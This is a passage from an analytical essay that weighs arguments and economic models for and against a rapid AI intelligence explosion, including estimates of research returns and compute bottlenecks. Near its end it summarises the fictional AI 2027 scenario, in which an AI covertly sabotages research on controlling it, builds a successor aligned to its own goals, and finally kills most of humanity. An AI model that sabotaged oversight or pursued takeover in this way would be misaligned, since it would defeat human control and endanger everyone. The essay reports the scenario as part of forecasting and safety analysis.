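Chollet also mocked the idea of intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517. The second example supports Chollet's view at least as well, because human brains hardly changed in those five hundred years and the advances came from culture. The chimpanzee is the better example, because chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded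 by human culture and still do not learn engineering.

Another of Chollet's arguments, based on the "no free lunch" theorem, fails altogether. Under this theorem, roughly speaking, no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist critical of the essay, called the theorem trivial because it shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. Real problems are not random. If the theorem ruled out machines better at design than people, it would also rule out people better at design than mice.

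### Does anything support the growth assumption?

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the most thorough criticism of the proportionality thesis. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

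His first point is that the burden of proof falls on believers in an intelligence explosion, because growth like this is rare and usually stops when it does occur. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion. Believers must therefore show both that machine intelligence is growing fast and that it will keep doing so through many orders of magnitude.

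Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Discoveries get harder to make over time because researchers make the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. A bottleneck in one part of the process may also hold back the rest. Chips are approaching physical limits, and better hardware has not made machines proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

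Chalmers offered one example in support of the argument. He wrote that the difference between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, and that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything themselves. These criticisms are right, and the example gives the argument little support.

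Thorstad thinks Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't fill the gap either. Bostrom modeled a machine's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. To get growth faster than exponential, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as machines become more intelligent. He based this on the claim that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But effort had grown enormously, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

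Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports that exponentially growing computing power has produced at best steady gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one of the opponent's, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already made the general point that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other. It is safer to use a measure with natural units, such as how long machines would take to make the discoveries that people would have made in ten years.

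Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Such a bottleneck would rule out infinite growth, but it could still allow a decade of AI research to be done in about a year.

Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also says his reasons do not show that the full hypothesis is physically impossible. His paper is therefore a strong case against the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, and against confidence in machines as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice, but a much weaker case against a short, sharp acceleration.

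### Replacing "unquestionably" with a number

The most useful reply to critics of the growth assumption is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), published a decade before Thorstad's paper. Yudkowsky observed that many people had questioned Good's "unquestionable", and he treated it as an open problem how much a machine's thinking would improve for a given amount of thought put into improving it.

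He introduced the problem with the first nuclear reactor, while warning that he was not arguing by analogy. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team reached a k of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Had they all come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An intelligence explosion likewise depends on how soon each improvement takes effect, as well as on how large it is.

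Yudkowsky then described three positions. If k is well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this position resembles Lighthill's about the combinatorial explosion, in which ten times the work adds only one unit of performance. A machine that does a million units of work gains six units of performance, and putting those six back into the work raises the total only to about 6.000003. If k is slightly above 1, as it roughly has been for the world economy, AI gradually speeds up growth. If k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an explosion.

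Yudkowsky argued for the last of these from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the gains did not become exponentially harder. *New report*, his short summary of the paper, adds that the growth of our ancestors' brains suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. People invented farming and science without being able to enlarge or rewire their own brains, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself.

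This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers a couple of million years, but like that example, it reveals little about progress beyond the human level. It may not even be a fair sample of progress up to that level, since we necessarily descend from a lineage in which intelligence was an advantage, a bias that Yudkowsky discusses. The point about rewiring is stronger and does not depend on fossils. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed it in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), where they listed advantages that a digital mind would have over a human one at the same level of ability. Its owners could copy it, run it faster, give it more hardware and edit it directly.

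These advantages matter because they could increase the amount of research being done. Diminishing returns mean that a fixed amount of research produces less and less, but the amount is not fixed if a company can run a million copies of its best researcher. Thorstad concedes in a footnote that his claim is about the yield of each unit of research, not about how many units machines could supply. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

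### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that science runs into a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because the more deeply people study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that people can get the software for human-level AI only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience would have to accelerate massively for people to understand the brain in detail by 2045, and they saw no sign of this.

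The engineer Igor Aleksander raised a similar objection, that designing a superhuman mind requires complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a route quite different from the brain's, so their users need not understand the brain first. Events since 2011 favour his reply. Companies have trained language models that write essays and computer programs, though neuroscience is still a long way from explaining how people do either.

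Allen and Greaves thought a singularity "might one day occur", after a very long time. Their argument was about when it would arrive, and did not address whether AI progress would then accelerate. But it can be extended to that question. AI systems are becoming complicated, and nobody fully understands them, so each improvement may demand more specialised knowledge than the last. If it does, the brake would slow AI research by machines as well as by people. A million copies of a good researcher might overcome it for a while, but how long would depend on how fast the research got harder.

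## When would automated AI research speed itself up?

Economists have a standard model, published by Charles Jones in 1995 to explain economic growth, that weighs the number of researchers against the growing difficulty of their research. People who study AI have borrowed it because it replaces Good's "unquestionably" with a condition they could check, at least in principle.

### A model of research

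Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

How fast A improves depends on how much research people do and how hard the next improvement is to find. If L is research effort and c is a constant, then

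dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the research gets harder. If β were zero, the same team could improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the team's annual percentage gain by about a quarter.

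A team of fixed size therefore slows down. To keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, L has to grow too. In the long run, each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. One doubling of A gives one doubling of L, which buys r more doublings of A. As with k in Yudkowsky's reactor, everything depends on whether r is above 1. In symbols, with a new constant c′,

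dA/dt = c′ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress fades. These values are only illustrations. If the first doubling takes six months, they give:

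| Growth in A | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 50 years |
| Infinite | 3.9 years | Never |

The table leaves out the moment of automation itself, which Eth and Davidson (2025) treat as a separate step in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it has human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of people as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and current models use roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. The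 estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for its customers.

This jump matters even if r is below 1. In the model, with λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast. With r = 0.75 the pace then falls, but it starts so high that twenty doublings take less than ten months, instead of the ten years they would have taken at six months each. So an intelligence explosion in the common sense is still possible with r below 1, even though progress would not keep speeding itself up. The real jump would probably be much smaller than 63-fold, because the formula ignores the chips that all those researchers would need for their experiments.

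### Why growth would stop short of infinity

In the r = 1.5 column, the fiftieth doubling would take about five hours and later ones less than a second, which no company could achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The equation would also fail because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research instantly, whereas a real AI system first has to design, train and test its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so growth cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the improvements are.

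Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if generations keep getting shorter, and quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Halving each time, as in Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed, meets this condition, and then even a small fixed gain per generation is enough. If generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity.

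Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that growth can be faster than exponential for a long time without becoming infinite at any date, and he thinks this more likely. If a system improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, its growth would keep accelerating, but its ability would always be finite. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up as machines shortened the loop, that progress would become exponential and very fast once they could shorten it no further, and that it would finally level off. He adds that this should not reassure anyone, since research that ran only ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

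He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the returns at every later level of ability. This is less of a problem for the looser claim that years of progress might fit into months, because knowing r over the next few doublings helps a lot in judging that claim.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could stop the loop. The first is diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It compared research effort with results in many industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while output per researcher was falling sharply. To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the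 early 1970s.

This result shows only that β is above zero, though people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some twenty times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. On those figures, r for chips was about 5, so each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of density even though the research got much harder. Bloom and colleagues based their measure of effort on spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so r for researchers alone would be lower.

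Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion. A fall in output per researcher could have other causes, such as badly run institutions, and it is hard to say whether these would affect automated researchers. The dispute matters less for the model than it seems, because r depends on how much progress additional effort has produced, whatever the reason.

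For AI itself, Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI research might produce much better ones within months, on the same chips.

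Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate r for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges with a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value are wide: 0.38 to 2.71, 0.73 to 2.09 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades.

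Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of training efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and find that the pace would rise tenfold after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

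The 17-month figure is unreliable. The same formula makes growth infinite about two months later, so the calculation runs close to the point where it must break down. The starting pace is also uncertain. A 700-fold gain in seven years is one doubling every nine months, and starting from that pace would make all the times twice as long.

The value of λ is also suspicious. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Perhaps some of the progress attributed to researchers came from something else that grew at the same time, most likely computing power. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

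All these estimates are based on human research, and there is some evidence that today's AI systems stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors could go on finding them at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The experiment covers only one task and one generation of agents, but it directly tests whether more spending on machine labour buys more progress, and at present it seems to stop doing so quite early.

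### Computing power and data

The second friction is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of automated researchers grows rapidly while the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well they can substitute thinking for experiments, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

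Suppose that researchers L and experimental computing power E both start at 1. If total research effort is

1 / (1/L + 1/E)

then it starts at one half and can never exceed 1, so even an unlimited number of researchers would only double it. If it is instead

(√L + √E)²

then it starts at 4, and a hundred times as many researchers raise it to 121, about thirty times the starting figure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion needs the second kind of relationship, as well as improvements that outrun the growing difficulty of research.

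They tried to find out which kind applies by looking at how research responds to changes in the relative prices of labour and chips. The answer depends on the size of the experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

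In response to this objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. This works if small experiments show what will succeed in large models. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the gain cancels out, because the same algorithms also make those models effectively larger.

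Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the initial stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Part of the past progress in software may therefore have depended on growing computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips than the historical figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues respond that researchers may have found methods that suit ever-larger models because they expected ever more chips, and that they would look for different methods if the supply stopped growing. This is plausible but speculative, because the leading companies have had little reason to do that research.

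Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Companies partly get around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from an automatic check of which ones worked. Much AI research allows similar checks, because researchers can make a change and see whether training goes faster. In biology, checking a result often requires a slow and expensive experiment on living things.

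For this reason Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere. The loop requires only narrow abilities. AI might get better and better at making training efficient while its judgement in work that is harder to check improves at an ordinary pace.

### Slow tasks and slow training

The third friction is tasks that are hard to automate. Thorstad's tenfold ceiling for a process that is nine-tenths automated applies directly to AI research, but the ceiling rises as automation spreads. It is a hundredfold when 99 per cent of the work is automated, and it disappears when all of it is. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and chip research could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult,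 however, so the result shows only that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" on the way. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one, that process may eventually need almost no resources. Improving it further then hardly matters, and overall progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, if the programs that control a chip's calculations reach half of the chip's maximum speed, they can at most double in speed. A few months of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence that the pace will last.

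The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automation. In a passage quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and because researchers can check the answers. He thinks an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work a week as a person, since AI already works about ten times as fast and does not stop for nights or weekends. This is a good reason to expect fast progress on the parts of AI research that have a clear score, but it gives less reason to expect fast progress in choosing which large and expensive project to attempt, since the answer may take months to come in.

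That delay is an example of the fourth friction, processes that take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers were. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its initial training, and more efficient training could produce an equally capable model in less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far these methods can go.

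### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The estimates of r apply to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself today, with no further growth in human researchers or chips. Two of the nine authors work at METR, which says that it assesses the risks of advanced AI and so needs to know whether to expect an acceleration (METR, 2026).

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is more than 1.

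- How much faster do algorithms improve when research effort grows faster? Efficiency has tripled each year, and so, roughly, have the number of staff and the computing power for experiments, which gives a ratio of 1.
- How much does better efficiency raise ability? A doubling goes with about 4.5 ECI points.
- How much does one more ECI point add to research effort? There is almost no evidence on this.

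Since the last figure is missing, they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points must at least double research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (nearer 17 with compounding). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15 per cent more productive.

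They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that a later model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to meet the threshold.

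The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and because faster engineers do not shorten the time research spends waiting for chips. A lower figure would further support the conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But the gain of 9 per cent per point is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. If AI had doubled productivity over the first twelve points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

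The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Their assumption about research effort, however, could make their threshold too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than they assumed, algorithms are improving less for each unit of effort and the threshold is higher.

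So the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It is some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by the middle of 2026, but it is little guide to how far off one was. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI was already speeding up research there, though that speedup could be real without being self-sustaining.

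### Why the estimates disagree

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued that an intelligence explosion was less likely than many people thought. According to Smith's summary, they said that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more research money than the last, and when they estimated a model of recursive self-improvement, they found that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

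This is a useful correction for anyone who looks only at the speed of progress. But, as with chips, ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. How quickly progress gets harder also depends on the unit used to measure it. If the algorithms stay the same, each additional ECI point takes about 17 per cent more computing power at every level, so each point requires a larger increase than the last. To show that progress would fade, one has to show that the effort it requires grows faster than AI can add research effort.

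Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Ho and Whitfill's figures bear on what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask about the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. Both could be right, because more research might bring large improvements even if each new model still adds too little research to keep the loop going.

The rest comes mostly from differences in what people count. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers. If they drew a subfield too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress, which could make r too high or too low. Garicano and Imas looked at spending, much of which goes on chips. Computing power and software improved together over the years these estimates cover, so it is hard to separate their effects, and attributing too much of the progress to researchers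 makes r too high.

Estimates of r may be too low. Most measures of progress leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. They also use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model. For a given level of ability, that cost has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. And if a thousand mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, making AI cleverer could add more to research than the calculation of r accounts for.

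Economists have tested this kind of model on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, with research staffs that grow slowly. Applying it to millions of researchers who appear almost at once means extrapolating far beyond those cases, whatever the value of r.

Whitfill is an author of three of these papers and Davidson of two, so the disagreement is not really between two camps. Much of it is about numbers that AI companies could supply. They have published no figures on how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see how much each achieves. That would be expensive, so as a substitute they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice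 the chips, or both.

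## What routes to a sharp transition have been described?

Automated research accelerates if its advances speed up further research more than growing difficulty slows it down. This could happen in several feedback loops. A program that edits its own code might complete many cycles a day inside one building, while a loop that includes chip factories would take years per cycle and be visible to outsiders.

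### A program that rewrites itself

Around 2000, Yudkowsky developed a version of Good's argument that starts with a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve itself. It could begin well below human level at most things if it could program well enough to find useful changes to its own code. It would test a change, keep it if it helped, and then run as the new version, which could find improvements that the old one had missed. Each cycle would take as long as writing and testing some code. Yudkowsky thought that such a program might go from modest ability to far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours. A small team could do this on its own computers, so outsiders might notice nothing until the program acted in the world.

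Around 1980 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program made of rules of thumb that could also change its own rules. In 1981 and 1982 it helped him win a national tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships, and he gave it about 40 per cent of the credit. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it stalled. Yudkowsky later discussed it as a loop of self-improvement that was real but too weak to keep itself going.

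Modern AI makes the original picture less likely. A neural network's abilities depend on billions of numbers set during training, and no one, including the network, can read and tidy them up like ordinary code. Substantially improving a leading model requires more training, which needs a data centre and usually takes weeks or months.

### Could one project pull far ahead?

If a seed AI worked, a single team could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. He estimated that the economy had doubled every few hundred thousand years among hunters, about every thousand years among farmers, and about every fifteen years since industrialization. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

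Hanson doubted that one project would keep the gains to itself. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another and which keeps them secret until it can take over one industry after another. Many firms make tools that help make tools, yet none has done this. His explanation was that progress comes from many small discoveries across the economy, so a firm does better by trading and copying than by working alone. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build software that would help his team build better software. The software was years ahead of its time, but it did not enable the team to take over any industry.

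Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the engineer's brain. A better text editor helps an engineer write but doesn't improve the engineer's brain. An AI could improve the system that makes the improvements, and he thought the history of firms was a poor guide to that process.

A lead in time also matters more as growth gets faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path thirty days apart. If their systems double in ability once a year, the leader's system is 6 per cent more capable, but if they double every ten days, it is eight times as capable. So Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether one project could dominate was partly about how fast growth would be.

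Since 2008 the AI industry has looked more like Hanson's description. Several companies have models of similar ability, staff move between them, and good ideas spread within months. But Hanson also admired Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. General learning methods have done far better, which favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on finding a good general design. Neither observation shows what would happen once machines did the research.

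### From software to factories

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. In the first, AI improves the software that produces AI, which can happen inside one company on the chips it already has. If AI also designs better chips, they call the result an AI-technology explosion. If AI and robots also build the chip factories, the machines inside them and the power stations, they call it a full-stack explosion.

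The loops differ mainly in their delays. A company can install better software on all its chips at once, so one turn of the software loop may take days for a small change or months for a new model. A better chip helps only after a manufacturer has produced it in quantity. If a company was going to double its stock of chips in a year, and the new chips are twice as good as the old ones, it ends the year with three times its original computing power instead of twice, a gain of only 50 per cent. Factories are slower still, because a leading chip factory now takes several years to build, though robots might shorten that.

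The slower loops, through chip design and chip production, may go further than the software loop. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the software loop as substantial but bounded. If software reached its limits, better chips could still give the same programs more computing power, and more factories could do so after chip design reached its own limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore thought that the larger explosions could happen even if the software explosion stalled. These larger explosions would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast.

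The feedback loops would also differ in who gained power and how easily outsiders could detect them. A software explosion could leave one company or country in control, and outsiders would depend on leaks, official reports or unusually good products to know about it. An explosion in chip design could spread power more widely, because the work involves specialist firms in several countries. A full-stack explosion would need mines, electricity and land, so anyone with satellite photographs could see it.

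### The story told in *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that helps with AI research and starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The speed-up in the table compares software progress with and without AI, so a speed-up of 10 means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI.

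| Date in the story | Milestone | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed | 50 |
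| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher (Agent-5) | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

The last two speed-ups come from *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). All the speed-ups apply only to software. OpenBrain's stock of chips keeps growing at its normal pace, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

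In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which leaves China close enough behind that the American side is afraid to stop. China starts asking for an arms-control treaty in August, but American diplomats do not take up the offer. By September there are signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research into how to control it, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they slow down and people stay in charge. In the other they vote six to four to carry on, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. To do this, Agent-4 learns how its own circuits work and rewrites many of them as readable code. The company route therefore ends with something like Yudkowsky's seed AI, once machines are clever enough to read a neural network.

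### What makes the turn so sharp?

The first assumption is that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The scenario bases this on METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can handle had been doubling about every four months since 2024. If that trend kept speeding up, AI could by then complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, succeeding four times in five. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did.

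The rest follows from two guesses about each later step: how long human researchers would need for it without AI and without more chips, and how much AI would speed them up. If the speed-up rises from *a* to *b* by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, a step that would take people T years takes

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With the median guesses of Kokotajlo and Lifland, this gives:

| Step | People alone | Speed-up | Time with AI |
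|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

About 118 years of human research therefore fit into ten months. Each step is roughly five times harder than the one before, so diminishing returns are severe, but the speed-up grows even faster. If the speed-up stayed at 25 after the first step, the remaining two steps would take more than four and a half years.

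The chips are the same throughout, so automated researchers would have to make about 140 times as much progress per hour of computing time as people would. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this bottleneck at the start. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed in March 2027, and gets only a fourfold speed-up from them. The later figures depend on much better judgement about which experiments to run, and there is little evidence on how far judgement can replace computing power.

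The guesses are also imprecise. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the second step is 2.3 to 380 years of human work. At 380 years, with the same speed-ups, the step takes about six years instead of less than four months. For the last step, the range is 2.4 to a million years. In their simulation, the median arrival date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. They note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the takeoff forecast somewhat influenced the order and spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Changing the dates in the story would have meant a lot of rewriting. The model shows what one would have to believe to get a takeoff in a year, but it adds little independent evidence that one will happen.

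### What the public sees

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and only its leaders, a small team, some officials and spies know what it can do. The public gets a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027, four months after the company had the original. It first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a memo leaks to the *New York Times*. By then the company is making a year's worth of ordinary progress every week, so even a one-month delay leaves outsiders several years behind.

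In the AI Futures Project's race ending, AI directs the construction of robot factories in special economic zones in 2028, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with people. The project's starting point is that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is weak because a car factory buys in steel, parts and electricity, and its cars can't build another factory. The project also points out that insects and plants double in weeks, which shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, though not that engineers can achieve it. In this ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030 because they are in the way of its expansion.

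### Networks and better brains

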